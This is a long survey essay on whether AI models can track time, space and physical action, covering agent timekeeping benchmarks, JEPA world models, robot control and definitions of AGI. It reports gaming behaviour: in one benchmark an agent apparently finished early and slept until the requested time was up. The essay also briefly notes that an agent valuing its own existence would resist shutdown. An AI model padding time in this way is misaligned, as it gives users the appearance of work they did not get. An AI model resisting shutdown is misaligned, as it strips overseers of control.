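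The error disappeared when the software stated that the date had passed. Comparing 6 May with 5 June is easy, so the models must have failed to apply the result to their advice. Even models that avoided this mistake often assumed that the user had attended the check-up, though nothing in the notes showed this. Su and colleagues didn't test any models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the best agents may do better.

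### Working for a set time

The most thorough test of leading agents is Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's *AgentTime* (October 2026). Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and range from exam questions to programming, office work and AI research. It tests whether an agent can work for as long as someone asks, forecast how long a task will take it, and estimate afterwards how long it took. *AgentTime* evaluates Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness.

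One experiment tested whether agents could work for a set time by adding an instruction to each task, such as to work for a full 20 minutes. Every agent did every task three times, each with a different requested time, and the requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer ran out of the agent's sight, but all the agents could check an ordinary clock. The table gives typical errors as factors. An error of 2.86 times means that an agent asked to work for an hour would typically stop after 21 minutes or continue for nearly three hours.

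| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following a requested time | 2.86 times | 1.77 times | 1.18 times |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Typical error in forecasting its own time | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Typical error in looking back, without time cues | about 2.6 times | 5.4 times | about 2.6 times |

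Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It kept closer to the requested time on open-ended work, such as improving a program that could always be faster.

Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, which might have caused the difference. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 of the tasks. Fable was typically off by a factor of 3.1 in Claude Code and 3.0 in Codex. Astra was typically off by a factor of 1.1 in Codex and 1.3 in Claude Code. The harness mattered a little, but most of the difference came from the models.

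Having a clock doesn't always help a model keep to a time limit. In one run, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question but reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It wrote that it had checked "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window", and answered after 15 minutes. It had counted from its first look at the clock and left out the ten minutes before that.

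Astra's punctuality is less impressive in the runs where it may have just been filling time. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over work it had already done, which may or may not have been useful. The sleeping runs would disappoint a user who wanted an hour's work, but they are not failures of timekeeping. Sleeping also made some sense, because on most tasks the score was the same for the longest request as for the shortest, and it rose on only about a quarter.

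### Forecasting and looking back

The same agents were much worse at predicting how long a task would take when nobody set a time. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, even though it could match a requested working time to within a factor of 1.18. An agent can meet a requested time by checking a clock and working until the time is up, but to forecast a task's length it needs some estimate of its own speed.

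Most forecasts were too long, as GPT-5's were in Garikaparthi's study. Models repeating the durations people give for their own work can't fully explain this. In an earlier experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a task would take them and how long it would take a skilled professional. Fable 5's answers for the professional were about four times longer than for itself. For one very large programming job, it forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, which is about two years of full-time work.

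METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a well-known measure of progress called the "time horizon", which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they take skilled people. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people ten hours. People often mistake the horizon for how long the model can keep working, but the model may finish in a fraction of that time. A model could have a very long horizon and still have no idea how long it had been working.

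The agents could easily tell how long a finished task had taken, as long as the record of the run was intact. Across 23 tasks, their answers were almost exact when they had a tool that reported elapsed time. Even without any tools, Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07, because the record contained many clues, such as file dates and messages that a test had finished in 2.34 seconds.

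When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's error rose to 5.4 times, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. These figures may overstate how much the agents had relied on the clues, because the edited records also left out the models' hidden reasoning, which takes up most of the time on an exam question. Without the exam questions, the errors were much smaller, at 2.0 times for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The agents could probably still judge the length of a long job by the number of steps in the record, which is a reasonable way to estimate time but still depends on the text.

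### Are people any better?

Defenders of the models can reply that people also misjudge time and rely on clocks. The German physiologist Karl Vierordt reported in 1868 that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Psychologists have also documented the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own tasks will take. In 1962 the French geologist Michel Siffre spent two months in a cave without a clock and came out thinking the date was 25 days earlier than it was.

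The agents' errors don't closely follow the human pattern. The agents usually overestimate how long a task will take, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. Fable runs over when asked for a short duration and stops early when asked for a long one. This resembles Vierordt's law, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko think it happens because the requested duration has little effect on how long Fable runs.

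The reply works well against premise 2 of the critics' argument, that general intelligence requires a grounded sense of space and time, because people wouldn't qualify if general intelligence required accurate timekeeping without a clock. The reply is weaker as a defence of the models' own abilities. A person's sense of time is rough, but it runs in the background without any decision to consult it. People do get absorbed and lose track of an afternoon, but someone who meant to spend about a minute on a question would normally notice well before ten minutes had passed, whereas Fable had no signal of how much time had passed.

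### Does a clock solve the problem?

Garikaparthi thinks that adding timestamps from outside isn't enough and that models need either training with timing signals or a different design. One such design, *ChronoState* (2026), feeds elapsed time into the network as a separate number instead of writing it in the prompt. The number still comes from a clock outside the network. It probably has to, because anything that tells the time needs a process that runs at a known rate, and the fixed weights of a language model, unlike the brain, contain no such process. We don't usually say that people who rely on a watch can't keep time, so whether a clock removes a model's deficit or only compensates for it depends mostly on whether we count the clock as part of the system.

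A clock supplies the missing information, and a model can read "14:05" as plain text without a camera or body, so this gap in text-trained models is unusually easy to fill. But many models with access to the time still didn't use it well. TicToc's agents mostly ignored their timestamps, and some of Su and colleagues' agents worked out that an appointment had passed but then gave advice that didn't take this into account.

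These look like weaknesses in skill, and training seems to reduce them. The small models in TicToc improved greatly after training on people's choices. Astra follows requested times far better than Fable when both have the same kind of clock, though nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly why. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that the skill comes from rewarding models for following instructions about duration.

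While a model is writing an unbroken stretch of text, including its reasoning, it receives no new input, so it can't detect that it is running late until it stops to check the time. People keep receiving sensory input while they think. A harness could address this by interrupting the model periodically to insert the time.

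## Does training on video, simulation or robots supply what text lacks?

A harness can give a model the time in a few characters, but it's much harder to write down how a cup looks from behind or how firmly to grip it. Researchers have therefore tried adding images to a language model, training a model to predict what happens next in video, and training a model to control a robot.

### Adding images to a language model

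A common design cuts a picture into square patches, such as 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels for a picture of 224 by 224. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, green and blue value. The model multiplies this list by a table of learned weights to get a vector as long as the one it uses for a word, then adds information about the patch's place in the picture. The network processes the resulting vectors alongside those for the words.

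During training, such a model usually still predicts only text. If a photograph comes with the caption "a mug in front of a kettle", training strengthens whatever helps the model predict "in front of". It doesn't push the model to work out how far the mug's handle sticks out, because the caption doesn't mention that. So the model learns from pictures mainly what people chose to write about them, and Browning and LeCun's worry about what writers leave out applies to captions too.

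*Embodied3DBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, on more than 21,000 questions about simulated tabletop scenes. The models were fairly good at saying where objects were relative to one another, but much weaker at choosing where to grip an object or tracing the path a robot's hand should follow. Further training on 1.3 million similar questions brought large improvements, so the weakness came at least partly from the models' earlier training data rather than an inability to learn. But the same simulator produced both the training and test questions, so the improvements might not carry over to real scenes.

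### Predicting what happens next

Some world models predict the future by generating it as pictures. Google DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, learned to do this from 30,000 hours of video of platform games, without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. It has three parts:

1. The first compresses each frame into tokens.
2. The second compares successive frames and sorts the change between them into one of eight codes. Nobody tells it what the codes mean, but they come to match moves such as going left or jumping.
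3. The third predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and a code.

A person can then play inside the generated video by choosing a code at each step. Genie 3, from August 2025, generates three-dimensional scenes at 24 frames a second and keeps them consistent for a few minutes.

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts abstract summaries instead of pixels, so it can ignore details such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. That example comes from *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model built at Meta with this design. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA's approach as a shift from generative to predictive learning.

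V-JEPA 2 learns by filling in gaps. The software cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them. A network called the encoder, E, turns the visible blocks into vectors. A second network, the predictor P, receives those vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the hidden blocks' vectors. A copy of the encoder, E′, processes the whole clip and supplies the vectors P should have predicted. Training minimises

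error = | P(E(visible blocks), hidden positions) − E′(whole clip) |.

The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the hidden blocks only. If P predicts (0.2, 0.9) for a block and the target is (0.5, 0.7), the error is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Under this objective, if the encoder gave every block the same vector, the predictions would always be right but the model would have learned nothing. To prevent this, training never adjusts E′ directly to reduce the error. Instead, the weights of E′ are a moving average of E's recent weights, so the target changes slowly.

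Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. Unlike tokens of text, frames of video come at a regular rate, so a model can learn from them how long things take. In one test, V-JEPA 2 and a small added classifier predicted what someone in a kitchen would do one second after a clip ended. The right action was among the top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over the different actions, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which used a language model. Accuracy fell for predictions further into the future.

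### From watching to moving an arm

V-JEPA 2's first stage of training doesn't teach it what its own actions would do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling a robot arm. Seven numbers describe the arm at each moment: three for its position, three for its angle and one for its gripper. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, a quarter of a second later. The new predictor learns to minimise

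error = | P(frames, arm positions and actions so far) − E(next frame) |.

To plan, the system needs a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its new position. It tries 800 random actions in the predictor and keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the encoded goal. It then draws new candidates similar to the best ones, and goes through ten rounds of this before moving the arm once. Then it takes a new picture and starts again.

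The researchers tried this in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on more than a million recordings before the researchers trained it further on the same collection of arm recordings. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
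|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65 | 10 |

In one of the labs, the researchers also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a world model that generates video and had trained on 20 million hours of it. V-JEPA 2 picked up the cup and put it elsewhere in 80% of attempts and did the same with the box in 50%, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. On the separate task of grasping a box, both succeeded 20% of the time. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many candidates in each round. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a robot doesn't need to imagine every pixel, although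 there were only ten attempts per task.

Sixty-two hours is very little practice, but people did some of the system's planning. To move a cup, it needed a sequence of three pictures: the cup in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The system could take 16 seconds over each action only because nothing else on the table was moving. Assran and colleagues didn't test people, but most people could move a cup in a couple of seconds without pictures.

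Newer JEPA systems have reduced some of these problems. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the summaries, the predictions and the choice of actions together. Compared with earlier JEPA planners, this raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. It also made planning 32 times faster. The system still fails at more than half of the long tasks, which most need planning.

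### Robots that run on language models

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, builds directly on a language model. Its developers divided each part of a movement, such as how far to go left or how much to turn, into 256 steps, so that a movement becomes a short string of whole numbers, which the model can write the same way it writes a sentence. They trained it on robot recordings mixed with pictures and text from the web.

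RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations missing from its robot recordings, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It could choose a rock when asked for an improvised hammer, which it must have learned to do from the web. But it didn't learn any new movements from the web and could only use the ones in its robot recordings for new purposes. This fits the findings on word ratings, in which language models matched people least on movement.

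Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's model from March 2025, works on the same principle and could learn short new tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations, though a person often needs only one. A model trained from scratch would need far more than 100, which suggests that general training on words and images gives a robot a useful start.

A language model can also direct a robot without controlling its motors. *Butter-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2025) tested this by having models direct a robot vacuum cleaner to help deliver butter in an office. The model chose where to drive and when to take a picture, while other software controlled the wheels. The tasks included finding a package, working out which bag probably held the butter, and waiting until someone had taken the butter. People averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%, and GPT-5 scored 30%.

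In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot one way and then the other until it lost track of which direction it was facing. Its egocentric tracking failed even though the system had a camera and could move. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specially for reasoning about physical tasks, scored 27%, well below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. So more training on the physical world doesn't reliably make a model better at navigating it.

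Some of the tasks tested social as well as spatial sense, and all of these models date from 2025. Leading models have since matched people at drawing floor plans from photographs. That is easier than guiding a robot in one way, because the photographs stay the same while the model works. A robot has to update its estimate of where it is every time it moves.

### Practising in simulation

Robot practice is slow and expensive because someone has to pick up the objects the robot drops. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), from Li's company World Labs, describes a way to do most of it in simulation. The company's engineers record a real robot, the objects around it and a demonstration of the task, then build a simulation that behaves like the original. They vary the lighting, clutter, friction and position of everything, and train the robot's control program in thousands of versions.

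World Labs reports that robots trained only in simulation worked for an hour at a time without help. They routed a power cord around a refrigerator, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of a pile. Its engineers also tested versions of a control program for passing a cube from one hand to the other, running each version 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on a real robot. The versions that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, so developers can reject weak versions without using a robot. World Labs doesn't give human scores for comparison or say how fast the robots worked. Each task also had its own carefully matched simulation, so the results don't show that a robot could make breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen.

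A simulation consists only of numbers and rules, yet a control program trained in simulation could handle a real cable without having touched one before. This counts against the idea that grounding requires a learner to have its own contact with real objects. But these programs did practise acting, with a simulated body in a simulated space, and learned from their mistakes, so the result doesn't show whether a system could do as well by only reading or watching.

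### What AMI Labs and World Labs have shown

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and Dina reports that he raised about $1 billion in initial funding for Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), based in Paris. AMI is pursuing the JEPA approach. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* describes its partnership with Nabla, a healthcare company, to simulate work in busy medical settings. In September 2026 AMI's vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

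The public evidence for AMI's approach therefore still comes mostly from V-JEPA 2, which Rabbat and LeCun worked on at Meta, and from academic papers such as Balestriero's. That is a reasonable basis for a research programme, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the approach works at the scale of a leading language model.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that takes in text, pictures, video and depth maps. Each picture comes with the position and angle of the camera, so the model places it in three-dimensional space instead of in a sequence. Given a few photographs of a building, Atlas can generate the view from a position where no photograph was taken. It makes up the house next door when given one photograph of a garden, but gets the house right when given three photographs that include it.

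When estimating the distance to each point in a set of photographs, Atlas was off by 2.5% on average, compared with 2.9% for the best of five specialised systems. It beat or equalled all five on six of the seven datasets. Human raters also preferred it to other video generators at following a planned camera path, choosing it over Google's Gemini Omni Flash 81% of the time. That comparison somewhat favoured Atlas, because it received the exact path while the others received a description in words.

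Atlas is good evidence that a model can represent the shape of a place accurately when its training data contain that shape. It is weaker evidence about tracking, because in the distance tests the software supplied each camera's position, while a person who walks into a room has to work out where they are.

By 12 November, World Labs had opened Atlas to developers (World Labs, *Research & Insights*), and the chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). AMD will pay in its own shares, and the deal is due to close by the end of the year (Lilly, 2026, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*). The price shows that AMD expects spatial models to be useful, but it isn't evidence that they lead to general intelligence, since good tools for games, films and robots could be worth that much on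 their own.

Li and LeCun mean somewhat different things by "world model". In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI", and LeCun says it is becoming a buzzword. For LeCun, a world model lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Li's company divides world models into renderers, which show how a place looks, simulators, which work out how it behaves, and planners, which choose actions. V-JEPA 2 with its robot training is a planner that can't generate images, while Atlas generates excellent images but doesn't choose actions.

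The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that the term "world model" has a settled meaning, and that world models will produce general intelligence. Her first doubt is clearly right. The second is harder to judge, but the published results so far support it. They cover recognising actions, drawing scenes and moving objects, and none shows a world model writing a legal argument or learning a new branch of mathematics. LeCun can reply that the approach is young, and that language models looked unimpressive at the same stage.

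### Does seeing improve other kinds of reasoning?

If the critics are right that thought rests on a sense of space and time, giving a model senses should help it even with problems that don't involve seeing. Chalmers considered an early comparison, the exam scores OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 with and without vision. Both versions scored the same on the American bar exam and on the reading and writing part of the SAT, a college entrance test. On the GRE, a test for graduate schools, the version with vision scored six points higher out of 170 in mathematics and four points higher in the verbal section. On two school mathematics contests marked out of 150, it scored 12 points higher on one and 6 points lower on the other.

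These differences are small and don't all go in the same direction. Some of the questions also had diagrams, so a model may have scored higher only because it could see them. The comparison is now old, but it was already hard to reconcile with the idea that a model without vision lacks the foundation of reasoning.

A better test gives two models the same text and adds pictures for only one of them. Tian Yun, Chen Sun and Ellie Pavlick did this in 2021 with two small models and found that the versions with pictures were not significantly better at understanding language. Whether vision can help also depends on how developers add it. For Llama 3.2, Meta kept the language model's weights fixed while training the added visual parts. This preserved the model's abilities with text, but it also meant that training on images couldn't improve how the model reasons about text.

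There is better evidence that learning from text helps with vision. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of text before giving them any images. Training on reasoning-heavy text, such as code and mathematics, made the models better at reasoning about images later. This is the opposite of what we would expect if all abstract thought were built on perception. Perception could still contribute something, though, and a model trained on video from the start might behave differently.

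*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026) makes the contrast between text and vision look less sharp. It compares how text models and image models arrange the same things. For instance, if a vision model gives images of two harbours similar vectors, a matching text model should give their descriptions similar vectors too. A small JEPA trained only on text matched a vision model better than ordinary language models did, including some up to 660 times its size. It had 109 million weights and was trained on 116 billion tokens, less than a hundredth as many as the larger models.

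*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026), a French news report, credits the study to LeCun and Balestriero and quotes an enthusiast who thinks it proves LeCun right. The study partly supports him, because it suggests that predicting the next token is a wasteful way to learn. But it also weakens his case against text. If a small model can learn from words alone an arrangement that resembles a vision model's, much of that structure must be in the words.

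The training text, though, consisted of descriptions of pictures from the web. Each picture had three descriptions, two of them generated by a program from the picture itself, and the JEPA learned from the fact that all three were about the same thing. So the text contained far more visual detail than ordinary writing, some of it extracted from the pictures by that program. The match with vision models was also far from complete. On a test with pictures and text from Wikipedia, where 1 would be a perfect match, the score of a smaller version levelled off at 0.125 after training on the descriptions of 50 million pictures.

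Training on visual or movement data clearly helps with tasks that involve seeing and moving. The evidence that it improves general reasoning is weak, at least for the ways developers have added it so far.

### Does watching count as grounding?

A system that learns from video gets samples of how things look and how long they take, which text can't give it directly. If grounding requires only that a model's internal states depend on the things they represent, there is a good case that V-JEPA 2 is grounded after its first stage of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about recorded experience implies that V-JEPA 2 still learns secondhand, as a text-trained model does. Harnad's test also requires handling things, which a system that only watches can't do.

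A classic experiment supports a distinction between watching and acting. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day on a kind of carousel. One kitten walked around, and its movements carried a second kitten in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kitten that walked developed normally. The one in the basket didn't put out its paws when the researchers lowered it towards a surface, and didn't avoid an apparent drop. It hadn't learned how its own movements changed what it saw.

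The passive kittens caught up after about two days of moving freely. V-JEPA 2 was similarly trained on a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of data about the actions of a robot arm. People controlled the arm, so the model learned the effects of movements without making any itself. Genie's results also hint that a model trained on video needs little data about actions. It learned from video alone that a game character can make a few distinct kinds of move, and its developers needed only about 200 examples with the real controls to connect those moves to the buttons of a new game.

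Video can therefore teach a model a good deal about what actions do, because it is full of people doing things, but it can't teach the model which command moves a particular robot's arm to the left. V-JEPA 2 had trouble with this when the base of the arm was out of the camera's view, because the picture then didn't show which direction counted as forward. More video doesn't fill this gap, but a small amount of data that pairs commands with their results fills much of it.

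## Does general intelligence or superintelligence require a body?

A robot has to learn which of its commands moves its arm to the left, but a system that only proves theorems does not. Whether such a system could still be generally intelligent depends partly on how minds learn and partly on which tasks "general" covers.

### Definitions that leave physical tasks out

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article about military technology. Gubrud meant systems that could stand in for human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists, using it more narrowly for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

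In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) review these and seven other definitions and side with Legg and Goertzel. They think the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. On their scale, a "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The top level, artificial superintelligence, outperforms all humans on non-physical tasks, so it doesn't require a body either.

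In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues also leave out motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests to divide cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

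This definition requires senses but not a body. Seeing and hearing are two of the ten abilities it scores, so a text-only model can't score above 80%. A well-educated adult who was born blind would also lose points, though few people would say that this person lacks general intelligence. The score therefore partly measures how closely a system resembles a typical person.

GPT-5 scored lowest on storing new long-term memories, at 0%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires a match across the whole profile, so strengths in other areas can't make up for such a gap.

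### Definitions that include them

In 2010 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, asked whether a computer could make a cup of coffee. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists this "coffee test" among its definitions of AGI. To pass, a machine has to enter an average American home, find what it needs and make the coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later proposed five tests of AGI, one of which is to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. The other four, such as understanding a film and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, don't require handling physical objects.

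The forecasting site Metaculus hosts a question by Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*. One of its conditions is that the system, when connected to suitable robotic equipment and given instructions, can assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car. In October 2025, forecasters estimated that such a system would arrive in October 2033. Their estimate for a related question about "weakly general" AI, which has no robotics condition, was August 2027. The robotics condition can't explain the whole six-year gap, because the other conditions are also stricter.

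*Physical AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "Physical AGI", for a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and can learn new skills. It warns that physical grounding doesn't by itself make a system general. For example, a welding robot has a body and constantly touches metal, but it can only weld.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI is harder to classify. It requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Taken literally, that includes physical skills such as riding a bicycle, but ARC Prize tests for AGI with abstract puzzles and games.

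OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. But the closure is weak evidence, since OpenAI started hiring for a new robotics team in 2024.

Whether a system without a body could meet OpenAI's definition also depends on how "most" is measured. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI system that outperformed people at every one of them would still cover slightly less than half of the work, measured by pay. But many other jobs include some desk work, such as a nurse's notes or a builder's estimates, so counting tasks instead of whole jobs could push the total over half.

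| Definition | What the system must do | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Match skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | No, but it needs sight and hearing |
| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unclear |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Yes, taken literally |
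| Barnett | Pass several tests, including assembling a model car | Yes, for the car |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Yes |
| *Physical AI* | Act effectively across tasks, environments and bodies | Yes |

A chatbot fails the coffee test because it has no hands, so its failure isn't evidence about its mind. People who say that intelligence needs a body usually mean something else, such as that a body is part of what intelligence is, or that a mind can't develop without one. They may also be making a practical claim, either that much human work requires a body or that building robots is the quickest way to AGI.

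### Is a body part of what intelligence is?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are already AGI. They count a system as generally intelligent if it performs well, and not just superficially, across many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they answer the objection that these models have no body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent.

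Hawking's example is a good argument against the idea that being able to move is part of being intelligent. It doesn't show that a mind can develop without movement, because Hawking was an active child and his illness wasn't diagnosed until he was 21. He also kept his sight and hearing, and his body still got tired and hungry.

Some researchers think AI lacks those internal signals. According to UCLA Health, Akila Kadambi and colleagues argue in the journal *Neuron* that AI systems need "internal embodiment", meaning a body that interacts with the world and an awareness of that body's own states, such as fatigue and uncertainty. But they propose building functional analogues of this into AI, and a program can track its uncertainty or its remaining computing budget without having a body or feeling anything. Their argument also concerns how AI systems behave and how far people can trust them,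 and a very intelligent system could still be untrustworthy.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that human reason depends on the processes that keep the body alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that staying alive is just a difficult, long-running goal in a complicated environment, and that a hard enough goal in a digital environment could require as much intelligence. Chalmers's distinction between human thought and all possible thought applies here too. Damasio may well be right about people, but other kinds of thought might not depend on a living body.

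### Ma and Narayanan's argument

Ma and Narayanan start from five established definitions of intelligence and extract four properties that they think would satisfy all of them. They then ask whether each property requires grounding and whether it requires a body.

- **Motivation** requires grounding. An agent with a goal has to rank some situations above others, and the patterns among symbols don't provide a ranking.
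- **Prediction** requires neither. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistics.
- **Understanding causes** requires an agent to act and see what changes. The environment needs consistent rules, but it can be digital.
- **Learning from experience** requires feedback about which results are good, and a way to get more of them. Programs have learned chess and Go in this way without a body.

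They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. Their example is an internet agent that sells code fixes with help from a cooperative human.

The argument is sound if we accept its definitions, but its conclusion is narrower than it looks. The chess program AlphaZero arguably has all four properties on a chessboard. It tries to win, predicts how games will go, finds out which moves lead to wins, and improves with practice. Ma and Narayanan describe intelligence as mastery of one's own environment. AlphaZero is intelligent by that standard, but it is not generally intelligent. A definition of general intelligence would also need a condition on how many environments the agent can master. If those include physical environments such as kitchens, we again have to ask whether the agent needs a body.

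The human helper in Ma and Narayanan's example also weakens it. They require all the ideas to come from the agent, which is fair if we are judging its thinking. But the human has hands, a bank account and a lifetime of experience in carrying out vague instructions, so the agent still depends on someone else's body.

They leave open whether text alone can ground meaning. On their account, though, a model that only reads would still not understand causes, because it never acts and sees the result. A model that runs code in a harness does both. Their paper is therefore a better defence of today's agents than of language models on their own.

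### How far do their opponents disagree?

Paolo and colleagues argue that embodied AI is the necessary next step towards AGI. This seems to contradict Ma and Narayanan because the two papers use "embodied" differently. Ma and Narayanan use it to mean present in physical space, while Paolo and colleagues apply it to anything that perceives, acts on and learns from its environment, such as an intelligent router that adapts to the traffic on a telephone network. They allow that environment to be digital, so Ma and Narayanan's internet agent has a body by Paolo and colleagues' definition.

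Once we allow for this, both papers recommend an agent that acts, gets feedback and learns from it. Paolo and colleagues' remaining objection is mostly that language models are static. Engineers choose and shuffle the training data, and the finished model can't update itself in light of what happens to it. Paolo and colleagues even consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models, because those systems keep learning from how people respond.

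This is a serious criticism, and people with quite different views share it. Hendrycks and colleagues found much the same weakness when they scored GPT-5 at 0% for long-term memory. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, wrote in January 2026 that agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job. But a body wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot with fixed weights would be just as static. A text-only agent could avoid being static by continuing to update its weights.

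Paolo and colleagues also want agents to value their own continued existence, so that they learn to care about what is true. They expect such agents to be easier to align with human values. That seems optimistic, because an agent that values its own existence has a reason to resist being switched off.

The fact that every known intelligent being has a body doesn't show that intelligence requires one. These beings are also all animals that evolved on Earth, and we can't tell which of their shared traits matter. The only way to find out is to build something without a body and see what it can do.

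### Can a system become intelligent without one?

Morris and colleagues accepted in 2023 that an AI system might need experience of the physical world to learn some cognitive tasks. There is now much more evidence about this, especially from mathematics. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra decided with five months left in the year that the forecast had failed, though on reflection the case was somewhat ambiguous.

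In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. People dispute who deserves credit for the method, but nobody suggests that the agents learned it through physical contact with fluids.

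GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The result is about space, though of a kind no one has physically experienced. Human mathematicians may get some help from picturing three-dimensional cases, but the model evidently managed without bodily experience of even those.

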